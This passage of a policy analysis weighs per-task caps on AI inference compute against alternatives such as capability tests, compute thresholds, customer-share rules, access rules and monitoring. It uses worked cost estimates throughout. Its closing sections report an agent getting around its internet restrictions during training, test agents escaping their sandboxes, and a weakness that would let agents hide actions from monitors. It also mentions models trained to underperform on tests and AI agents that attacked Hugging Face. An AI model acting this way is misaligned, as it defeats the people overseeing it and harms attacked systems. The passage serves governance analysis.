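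Avellar and Grunewald suggest deciding more automatically which customers need checks, by tying the threshold to a known quantity such as the amount of compute that chip makers produce each year. That suits their purpose, which is to keep the checks from spreading to ordinary customers as everyone's use grows. But it would move a cap on capability in the wrong direction, because production is rising and the cap would rise with it, while dangerous tasks came to need less compute.

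Tightening the cap also makes avoidance a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that each reduction increases the number of people who could break the rule and the number of sites that inspectors can't find, and that faster chips add to the problem. They suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow the decline, but they don't estimate by how much.

### What a delay is worth

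Seferis and Fist accept that no scheme can stop a determined developer forever. They consider their own a success if it makes a secret training run take at least three years, rather than the typical hundred days or so. By then, they argue, the leading models will have advanced and everyone else will have had time to react.

The best reply to the objection that a cap loses its force is that the delay gives defenders time to prepare. If a dangerous kind of run needs ten times the compute that the cap allows, and that requirement falls fivefold a year, the cap delays the run by 17 months. In that time a software company could use the same models, under supervision and with an exemption from the cap, to find and repair the flaws that an attacker would look for.

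But the reply is weaker for inference than for training. A secret project that finishes training a model three years late gains little, because the model is out of date. An attack on a hospital's network that comes 17 months late does just as much damage if nobody has secured the network by then. The delay also protects only against people who obey the cap or can't get around it, so an attacker with an eight-chip server and a good enough open-weight model doesn't have to wait.

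## What would a cap cost civilian users, and would it stop dangerous work?

Even if everyone obeyed a per-task cap, it would be worth having only if dangerous tasks needed more compute than the civilian tasks people value. Judging by the available figures, they often don't. At least one programming project used dozens of times more compute than the longest run in AISI's simulated network attack, while fraud and political manipulation can require very little.

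### How unevenly people use inference

Most calls to a language model are small. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of calls made through OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to hundreds of models. By late 2025, the average call had a little over 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output. A model with 10^11 active parameters uses about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP to process such a call, so a cap of 10^19 FLOP per task would allow nearly 8,000 average calls. The typical call is probably even smaller, because a few very long calls can raise the average.

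Programming calls often had more than 20,000 input tokens. During 2025, programming grew from about 11% of all tokens on OpenRouter to more than half. A cap would therefore affect programmers first, at least on OpenRouter, which many developers use.

A coding job involves many calls, and some jobs cost far more than others. Among the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the most expensive 1% each cost at least 290 times as much as the median session.

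Some people use far more than that. The Decoder reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard of AI use that covered more than 85,000 colleagues. Together they used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. That is 108,000 tokens per second around the clock, so many agents must have been running at once.

Estimates of what this cost differ widely. Fortune (2026) puts the top user's bill at more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* puts the whole company's bill at $900 million, which implies $15 per million tokens. Both are probably too high, because agents mostly reread cached text, which providers sell at a steep discount. If Meta's token mix and prices resembled those of the Bun port described below, which cost $2.10 per million tokens, the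 top user would have cost about $590,000 and the company about $126 million.

Some of this use was worthless. According to The Decoder, some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that people near the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, and that one developer blamed several outages on careless AI-written code. Meta dropped the leaderboard after public criticism. Meta would have lost nothing of value if a cap had stopped these jobs, but the same cap would also have stopped useful jobs of the same size.

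### Large civilian jobs

The best-documented large job is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer did this in May 2026 using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that AI agents translated the original 535,496 lines of code in about two days.

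None of the new code compiled at first. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then ran Bun's tests and repaired the failures until every test passed on all six types of machine that Bun supports. When one agent wrote a repair, two others checked it for mistakes and a fourth applied their corrections. Up to 64 agents ran at once.

The port took 11 days. Bun reports that it cost about $165,000 and used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 690 million of output and 72 billion read from the cache. For a model with 10^11 active parameters, processing the new input and the output takes 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is an average of 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than the peak speed of two H100s, so the rate caps in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are far too high to have affected it.

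The engineer estimates that three people who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the work by hand, and says the team would never have done it in practice. The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since repaired. These are his own figures, and he works at Anthropic, which made the model. But the port is hard to dismiss as padding, because it had to pass more than 57,000 tests on each of the three platforms for which he gives totals.

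A per-task cap of 10^19 FLOP would have allowed less than 1% of it. The engineer could have tried to call each of the code's roughly 100 components a separate task, but the components depended on one another, and he couldn't run the tests until they all worked together.

Other projects may be larger. Willison (2026) describes an emulator that lets programmers test software against a local copy of Amazon's cloud services. A large swarm of agents wrote it and recorded 29,684 changes in three weeks. Amazon's token count isn't available, but if each change took as much compute as the average one in the Bun port, the total would be about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is a guess, because a change can be one line or a hundred thousand.

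Not every project of this kind is valuable. Willison also quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, on several attempts to rewrite it in Rust. Stenberg's team had fixed more than 200 bugs in the original in just over three weeks, and none of the rewrites had those fixes.

In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts at the Erdős conjectures cost from under $100 to $1,384 each. At the assumed $10 per million tokens, the most expensive took roughly 3 × 10^19 FLOP. Including failed attempts, Epoch AI spent about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved.

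Investigating AI misuse can also take a lot of compute. At the same assumed price, the $400,000 of credits that Wijk and colleagues used to investigate the Hugging Face attack comes to 8 × 10^21 FLOP, six times as much as the Bun port.

### Hacking tests take less

Claude Opus 4.6's longer runs at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, used at most 2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/66 of the compute used for the Bun port. If AISI's count includes cached text that the model reread at every step, the actual compute could be lower by a factor of ten or more.

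Comparing AISI's shorter hacking exercises with coding sessions in dollars requires no assumption about the size of the model. None of the hacking runs cost more than $60, while one in a hundred of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected cost at least $178. A spending cap low enough to stop the most expensive of those hacking runs would therefore also have stopped more than one in a hundred of the coding sessions.

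The overlap arises because long runs help most when an agent can check its own work, as it can in porting software, proving theorems in Lean and hacking.

These tests could underestimate how many tokens serious attacks need. Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it ran out of tokens, and attacking a well-defended network might take billions. The attack on Hugging Face, the only real one in this comparison, may have used that many. Investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, the agents processed 6.5 billion, almost exactly as many as the Bun port. But that total includes everything the agents did, not just the attack.

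### Harms that need little compute

In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) estimated the compute behind several kinds of fraud and manipulation. He started from past cases, including automated political posts around the Brexit vote and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. He broke each case into steps such as writing a post, making an image or cloning a voice. He then ran each kind of step on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, and measured the computation it took. To allow for uncertainty, he repeated the calculation with different model sizes, message lengths and image resolutions.

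Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for even the high estimate of every campaign. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small could run such campaigns successfully.

The Brexit campaign had about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. If each post takes 100 tokens, a 30-billion-parameter model needs 6 × 10^17 FLOP to write 100,000 of them. One H100 could do this in three and a half hours at 5% utilisation. An attacker would also need accounts to post from and readers who believe the posts, and a compute cap wouldn't limit either.

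Experiments suggest that small models can write persuasive messages. Puri cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on political topics than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. A model of that size uses about 4 × 10^12 FLOP to write a 300-token message. The compute used for the Bun port would be enough to write 300 million such messages.

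He also cites two studies of Claude 3.5, a model much older than today's best. In one, its targeted phishing emails were as persuasive as emails written by human experts. In the other, it changed people's attitudes and behaviour more effectively than human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. Neither kind of task requires days of computation.

The compute needed to answer a dangerous biology question is harder to estimate. GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions that Ruiloba Portilla analysed, offers a rough guide, though it doesn't test weapons knowledge. The less heavily trained models scored 70% with about 8,000 tokens per question, and the more heavily trained ones did so with under 600. For a model with 10^11 active parameters, 8,000 tokens take 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, about as much as an average call on OpenRouter.

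A cap could still matter if the answer takes much more reasoning than that. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that someone who wants help with chemical or biological weapons may need high performance on only a few questions, and so can use a lot of compute on each. Extra inference would then let weaker models reach the necessary level. Puri thinks an attacker might design a deadly pathogen with minimal compute, but he didn't simulate this. He notes that the attacker would still need a laboratory to make the pathogen.

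### Three trial caps

The table orders these tasks by compute. The figures assume a model with 10^11 active parameters unless a row lists another size, and they count only the tokens the chips had to process. Estimates based on prices use $10 per million tokens. The Bun port cost $25 per million tokens processed, so these estimates could easily be two or three times too high.

| Task | Type | Tokens | FLOP | Basis |
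|---|---|---|---|---|
| One political message, 7-billion-parameter model | Potentially harmful | 300 | 4 × 10^12 | Assumed length |
| Average call on OpenRouter | Civilian | 6,400 | 1.3 × 10^15 | Reported tokens |
| Hard science question | Either | Up to 8,000 | 1.6 × 10^15 | GPQA-Diamond |
| 100,000 political posts, 30-billion-parameter model | Harmful | 10 million | 6 × 10^17 | Puri's case, assumed length |
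| The Last Ones, shorter run | Dangerous | Up to 10 million | 2 × 10^18 | AISI's token limit |
| One successful proof of an Erdős conjecture | Civilian | Under 10 million to 138 million | Under 2 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^19 | Price |
| The Last Ones, longer run | Dangerous | Up to 100 million | 2 × 10^19 | AISI's token limit |
| Translating a hospital's archive | Civilian | 1 billion | 2 × 10^20 | Invented example |
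| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Dangerous | 6.5 billion | 1.3 × 10^21 | Guess from transcripts |
| Bun port | Civilian | 6.6 billion | 1.3 × 10^21 | Reported tokens |
| Amazon's cloud emulator | Civilian | 29 billion | 6 × 10^21 | Guess from number of changes |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Civilian | 40 billion | 8 × 10^21 | Price |

Now take caps of 10^18, 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP per task. At the assumed price, they correspond to about $50, $500 and $50,000.

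| Cap | Civilian tasks it stops | Dangerous tasks it stops | Dangerous tasks it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | Proofs of at least four of the five Erdős conjectures, the archive, Bun, the emulator, the investigation | Both runs of The Last Ones, Hugging Face | Political posts, dangerous questions that need little reasoning |
| 10^19 FLOP | Some Erdős proofs, the archive, Bun, the emulator, the investigation | The longer run of The Last Ones, Hugging Face | The same, and the shorter run of The Last Ones |
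| 10^21 FLOP | Bun, the emulator, the investigation | Possibly Hugging Face | Everything else |

The lowest cap limits hacking the most, but it also stops every large civilian job in the table and still allows a disinformation campaign the size of the Brexit one. The middle cap allows about 50 million tokens. If each doubling of the budget helped about equally, Opus 4.6 would have completed about 14 steps of The Last Ones under that cap instead of 16. But if AISI's tokens were mostly cached text, even the longer run would fit under the cap. A cap of 10^21 FLOP stops no run of The Last Ones, and it is more likely to stop the investigation of the Hugging Face attack than the attack itself.

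Raising or lowering the caps wouldn't separate the dangerous tasks from the civilian ones, because the two kinds alternate throughout the table. However, these dozen tasks were chosen because they had published figures, and are not a representative sample of all inference.

### Puri's warning and the case for a cap anyway

In his survey of hardware controls, Ansari quotes Puri's warning that lowering compute thresholds to catch attacks using small models would disrupt much legitimate business and academic work. Puri based this on five kinds of civilian work: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing calls, detecting spam and training recommendation systems. Each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns he considered. He estimated that the compute for a single biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic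 content.

This comparison oversimplifies the problem for language models. Puri picked fairly heavy civilian workloads, some of which involve training. Ordinary chat uses far less compute than a disinformation campaign, so even a strict cap would not affect most people's conversations. His warning is much more convincing for agent runs and scientific work, where a low cap would stop valuable jobs and still allow a lot of fraud.

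Supporters of caps can reply that a limit on compute at least limits the scale of an attack. Puri accepts this for threats such as drone swarms and mass surveillance, where more compute directly increases harm, but argues that harm doesn't always depend on scale. Many people think the Brexit campaign influenced a major political event with at most 100,000 posts, and a single pathogen could kill a great many people.

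A stronger reply is that a cap doesn't have to stop every harm. Some attacks may be possible only in long runs, just as Opus 4.6 needed the larger budget to get halfway through The Last Ones. Preventing those attacks could be worth a lot even if phishing continues, and other laws already deal with fraud. On this view, the overlap with civilian work is a reason to let legitimate users apply for more compute rather than abandon the cap.

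Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP avoids the overlap altogether because it is about 770,000 times the compute of the Bun port. It would have almost no effect on today's civilian users, but it also wouldn't stop any of the dangerous tasks in the table. Aguirre expects liability and safety standards to handle those. Exceptions are needed only if a cap is low enough to affect hacking.

### Licences, exemptions and reviews

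A licence would let someone exceed the cap after explaining what the run is for. The most obvious drawback is delay. If a regulator took 30 days to decide, the 11-day Bun port would take 41 days. Applications would also cost about the same whatever the size of the job. If one took $5,000 of staff time, it would add 3% to the cost of the Bun port but make a $500 job eleven times as expensive, and most people would give up on the smaller job.

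The applicant would also have to say in advance how much compute the job needs. Bun's engineer could hardly have known this. At one stage, when told to make the code compile, his agents replaced broken functions with empty ones, and he had to change the instructions. A licence with no margin for such mistakes would run out partway through the job, while one with a generous margin could cover a second, undisclosed job.

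If exemptions were granted by sector, users would not have to apply individually. Hospitals and universities could get a higher cap automatically, but the sector that most needs one is software security, where defenders and attackers do much the same work. After the port, Bun's team had Claude carry out 11 rounds of security review. The team also set up a program that continuously feeds malformed input to Bun's code and passes the failures to Claude to fix. An attacker could use the same method to find flaws and not report them.

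A cap with no exemption for security work would hold back the people who repair software, but not attackers with their own chips. If there were an exemption, anybody who registers a security company could claim it. Puri adds that even when AI favours the defenders, many firms lack the money and staff to use it.

Research would need an exemption as well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord argued that inference scaling could give people an early look at powerful AI, because a system that costs $10,000 an hour can exist years before one that costs $1 an hour. Researchers could use that time to study what the cheaper version will do. Under a strict cap, only exempt institutions would have this opportunity.

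A simpler approach is to give a higher cap to anyone who proves their identity. Ansari considers identity checks for large compute customers achievable in the near term, and they might well deter a fraudster who fears prosecution. But verifying who a customer is doesn't establish what a run is for. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and any such scheme would have given OpenAI one of the highest caps.

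The last option is to review large runs and refuse only the harmful ones. Suppose a provider hosts 100,000 coding sessions a day and reviews the 1% that use the most compute. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 250 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 31 people. The reviewers would also have to read customers' prompts and code, which many companies would refuse to allow.

Most of that effort would be spent reviewing innocent users' runs. If one in 10,000 of the reviewed runs is an attack, and reviewers catch 90% of attacks but wrongly stop 1% of legitimate runs, they stop about 111 legitimate runs for each attack they catch. These error rates are assumptions, and better reviewers would lower them. A more basic problem is that the threshold would miss some hacking runs. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the most expensive 1% of sessions each cost at least $178, so none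 of AISI's shorter hacking runs would have been reviewed.

Reviewers could let a run continue while they examine it, which would spare civilian users the delay, but they would then sometimes discover an attack only after it had succeeded.

### Who would get the large runs?

Inference scaling already gives richer users better AI. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that OpenAI charges ten times as much for access to the model versions that use the most inference. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this ends an era in which everyone used the same AI, much as Andy Warhol said that the president and a man on the street corner drink the same Coke.

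A cap with no exceptions would partly bring that era back. With a cap of about $500 per task, a bank couldn't buy a better answer to a single problem than a student with $500 could, though the bank could still work on many more problems at once.

Licences would reverse this effect, because large companies can more easily afford applications and lawyers. Ansari warns that established AI companies could gain influence over whoever controls access to compute, at the expense of universities and open-source developers. A cap that applied only to customers would give AI companies a further advantage, since their own staff could keep running models for as long as they liked.

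The same problem exists between countries. Ansari cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues on countries with little or no AI computing capacity of their own. These countries have little prospect of influencing the rules. A hospital in one of them might have to ask a foreign government for permission to translate its archive in a single run.

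## What can rules do with inference compute without capping it?

A cap stops a run already under way, while most of the alternatives apply before a run starts. A government can set how much compute developers must use when they test a model, decide which developers the law covers, tell companies how to divide their chips between customers and research, or restrict access to the most dangerous models. Under any of these rules, an approved user could still use a billion tokens on one problem.

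### Testing at a stated budget

A safety test measures what a model can do with the inference compute the tester gave it. If customers can later give it more, the test may understate the risk. *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, calls this problem "evaluation staleness". It describes a hypothetical hacking agent built on a model below the training thresholds. The model looks safe when tested on its own with a standard budget, but with tools to run code and search the web, it works through a target's possible weak points, tries attacks on them and looks up newly published flaws. AISI's results on The Last Ones show a similar effect, since a test limited to 10 million tokens would have underestimated Claude Opus 4.6.

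Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call, and to test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Auditors could check the declaration against signed technical specifications and logs. Once an open-weight model is public, nobody controls its reasoning budget, so its developer would disclose the information in the model's documentation instead.

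A budget per call is too narrow for agents, because a single task can take hundreds of calls, as Caparelli Piochi notes. With a maximum of 100,000 tokens per call, an agent that makes 300 calls can use 30 million tokens. A declared budget would be more useful if it covered the whole run, including any sub-agents.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details the AI Act's requirements for the most advanced models, already requires developers to account for inference compute, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Caparelli Piochi would add technical annexes on declared compute budgets, tests at several budgets and logs of the model's reasoning.

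### Choosing a budget and going beyond it

Testing a model at the largest budget a provider sells can be impractical. Anthropic's Tier 4 customers could send 43 billion input tokens in 72 hours, which would cost $430,000 at the assumed price of $10 per million, and an evaluator needs several attempts at each of many tasks. A more sensible starting point is what a plausible attacker could spend. A criminal with $10,000 could buy a billion tokens. Ten test runs of that size would cost $100,000, which a large developer or a government institute can afford. If the evaluator records progress during each run, as AISI does, the same runs give results for smaller budgets.

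An evaluator can estimate performance beyond the largest budget tested by extending the curve. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Opus 4.6 gained 6.2 steps when its budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. If each further tenfold increase added as much, it would average about 22 steps with a billion tokens and all 32 with about 38 billion. But two points aren't enough to tell whether the curve is bending, and the 38 billion figure overstates the budget an attacker needs, because one complete run is enough. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts while averaging 22 steps. If Opus 4.6's attempts varied as much, some would succeed at around a billion tokens.

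Extrapolation is harder when every attempt fails. An agent with a true success rate of 1% would still fail a task 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, so an evaluator who sees 300 straight failures can't confidently rule out a rate just below 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 460 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

More generally, suppose an attacker can afford k attempts, and the evaluator wants to be 95% sure that the attacker's chance of success is below 10%. If that chance were exactly 10%, all k attempts would fail with probability 0.9, and n attempts would all fail with probability 0.9^(n/k). The evaluator therefore needs n failures and no successes, where

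0.9^(n/k) = 0.05, so n ≈ 28k.

For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is about 2,800 tests. AISI's shorter hacking runs cost around $10 on average, so testing one task would cost $28,000. The same number of 100-million-token runs of The Last Ones, at $1,000 each, would cost $2.8 million.

Splitting a task into stages can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to estimate a low success rate. If an attack has two hard stages and the agent gets through each once in 100 tries, a complete attempt succeeds once in 10,000. An evaluator who saves a copy of the simulated network after the first stage can test the two stages separately, with a few hundred attempts each, and multiply the rates. This works only if the saved copy resembles the state a successful agent would have reached by itself.

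All of these estimates are for one scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled after OpenAI changed two settings, so evaluators would have to repeat their tests when scaffolds improve, even if the weights stay the same.

Unlike a cap, a test can reveal that a short run that uses little compute is dangerous. It can also take place before a developer publishes a model's weights, which is the last chance to withhold them. But a test doesn't stop a run, and it covers only the tasks the evaluator thought of, while a cap also limits long runs on tasks nobody tested.

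### Thresholds that count inference

According to Caparelli Piochi, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched the performance OpenAI reported for o1. That amount of training compute is about a third of the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would bring such models under the law by converting their extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model would cross the threshold if its actual training compute plus this equivalent amount were high enough.

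In their example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and raises its inference compute from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP per request. They treat this increase as equivalent to multiplying training compute by 100, so the model counts as 10^26 FLOP and crosses the European threshold. They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, but it is four. The error hardly changes the result at their general rate, because they expect the gains to level off at about that point.

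The baseline is a bigger problem. By the 2-FLOP rule, 10^11 FLOP is enough for one token from a model with 50 billion parameters, so it can't be the normal compute for a whole request. An answer of 10,000 tokens from that model, which is unremarkable for a reasoning model, already takes 10^15 FLOP. Suppose the baseline were instead 400 tokens, about the average output of a call on OpenRouter. The 10,000-token answer would then use 25 times the baseline, and by Ord's rule of thumb the model would count as

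10^24 × 25^0.7 = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

just below the European line. The choice of baseline and exchange rate changes the result by a factor of ten.

Regulators would also have to decide which inference to count. If they counted what customers use, one customer with an elaborate scaffold could push a model over the threshold months after its release. The maximum budget the provider offers would be a more stable measure, but an open-weight model has no such maximum.

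Pistillo and Villalobos are unsure whether developers would find heavy inference worthwhile as a way around the law, since it makes every request more expensive. They also acknowledge that regulators would have to watch models far below the present thresholds for maths and coding, where they think inference can replace much more training. At the end of 2024 there were already hundreds of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

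Ord suggests a simpler version in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. The law would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them further for heavy inference. DeepSeek-R1 would presumably be covered, and nobody would need an exchange rate or a record of customers' use. Ord himself objects that this adds complexity and blurs the clear lines that make current thresholds effective. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, so the lower threshold could easily become the one that usually applies. That might be tolerable, since Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024.

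Both versions would impose duties on developers without limiting how much compute a model can use on a task. The duties would apply even before anyone started a long run, when a per-task cap would have no effect.

### A minimum share for customers

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed slowing the development of more capable AI by pushing compute into inference. Frontier companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. At least another 25% would go to safety research, and companies would have to publish the results so that they gain little by passing off other research as safety work. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Temporarily raising the customer minimum to 100% would amount to a pause, because chips that customers didn't need would have to stand idle.

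The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start the limits now.

A company with 100,000 chips would have 70,000 for customers, 25,000 for safety research and 5,000 for capability research. Every 14 chips that serve customers allow one chip of capability research, so a company that wants to do more capability research has a reason to sell more inference, including very large agent runs. A per-task cap would forbid the largest of those runs. If the cap reduced customers' demand to 56,000 chips, the company could use only 80,000 chips, 4,000 of them for capability research. It would have to leave the other 20,000 idle or cut its prices to attract more small jobs.

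The two rules also treat the same run differently. If a hacker buys 100 million tokens, the purchase counts towards the company's 70% minimum share. That minimum addresses a company's use of its models to build more powerful ones, which a cap on customers would not restrict.

To enforce the shares, AI Futures Project would give auditors the kind of access privileged employees have. It thinks protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient if penalties were harsh enough. Auditors would have to check that work labelled as customer inference really was customer inference, but they wouldn't need to decide where one task ends and another begins.

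A company could still get around the rule by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its models and send the data back. To prevent this, the company would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on its customers' data. Under a full pause, companies could also generate a stock of data beforehand, and their researchers could keep making inference more efficient. A fixed share gains most of its extra time while models are relatively weak, but the group would rather have that time later, when the risks are higher. A purely American rule would also work only for a limited time, because the group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American development stopped.

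### Duties on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would decide whom the law covers by the properties of companies rather than models. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a threshold could also count only spending on compute.

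They argue in part that training compute is becoming hard to define. If a model keeps learning while people use it, for instance, all the compute used to run it is arguably training compute. They also doubt that a system of hundreds of small models working in parallel is safer than one large model merely because each small model took less compute to train. A rule based on spending avoids both questions. They expect it to need fewer updates too, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

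Such a rule would also cover a company's internal use of AI. Ord points out that oversight under the AI Act begins only when a developer places a model on the European market, so a company could greatly improve its best model in private. He thinks this may strengthen the case for regulating companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the duties should be. For example, a government could require covered companies to report how much inference they use internally and to test their agents at that scale. But a spending trigger would miss most of the people a per-task cap is aimed at. Bun's port cost $165,000, which is less than 0.02% of $1 billion, and a criminal group with an eight-chip server spends nothing on developing models.

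### Access rules based on capability

A provider can also restrict what people may do with a dangerous model, however few tokens they use. Some companies already base their own safeguards on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, classifies Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

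A rule of this kind could block the 10-million-token run of The Last Ones, which a cap of 10^19 FLOP would allow. It would also allow the Bun port if the provider could tell the two apart. But a model's classification depends on the inference budget used in testing, so the same model could fall below the capability threshold at 10 million tokens and above it at 100 million. Ord suggests that regulators assume a large budget when they set capability thresholds. He thinks the AI Act would allow this and California's SB 53 would not.

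Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if dangerous abilities trigger the law, developers have a reason not to look for them. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking whether its score jumps.

As an alternative to the minimum shares, the group proposes that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before its developer used it to build the next one. This rule needs no capability test, but auditors would still have to decide which work counts as AI research.

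Monitoring is another way to act on what a run does. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded a system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the inference it monitors. If the price rose in proportion, monitoring would have added $33,000 to the cost of the Bun port.

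| Case | Cap of 10^19 FLOP per task | Alternative that could do more |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation written by a small hosted model | Allows it | Monitoring by the provider |
| Network attack with a hosted model, 100 million tokens | Stops it after 50 million | Access rules, from the first call |
| The same attack with an open-weight model on a private server | Can't be enforced | Tests before anyone publishes the weights |
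| AI company automating its own research | Allows it, if the cap covers only customers | Minimum customer share, nine-month rule |
| Long run on a dangerous task nobody has tested | Stops it | Monitoring, if it recognises the danger |
| Bun port | Stops it | Any of them would allow it |

### OpenAI's pause

Some of these rules assume that a company can switch off one kind of inference and keep the rest running. OpenAI did this twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume.

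The second pause came after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would wait until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had staged further attacks on its own system.

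The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October. By then, its test agents had found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and the company had fixed the flaws they used. OpenAI did not announce any of this until 23 October.

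The phrase "internal inference" suggests that the pause mainly affected OpenAI's own work. It didn't stop all agents for customers. CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 29 September OpenAI launched Dots, agents that carry out continuing tasks for users, and released GPT-6.1 Sol. It is unclear from OpenAI's statements whether customers could still use tools with its most capable public model.

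Even so, the pause shows that OpenAI could identify the inference it wanted to stop by model and tool access, without counting tokens or defining a task. A regulator could write an emergency rule in the same terms. Such a rule would be harder to apply to customers' use, because the company would lose revenue and its customers would lose running services, whereas OpenAI mainly lost research time in this pause.

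Stopping a run also took longer than planned. The run that led to the September pause should have shut down automatically, but Business Standard reports that staff had to stop it by hand, about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

The public accounts of the pause and of the repairs that ended it come from OpenAI. In a separate review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.
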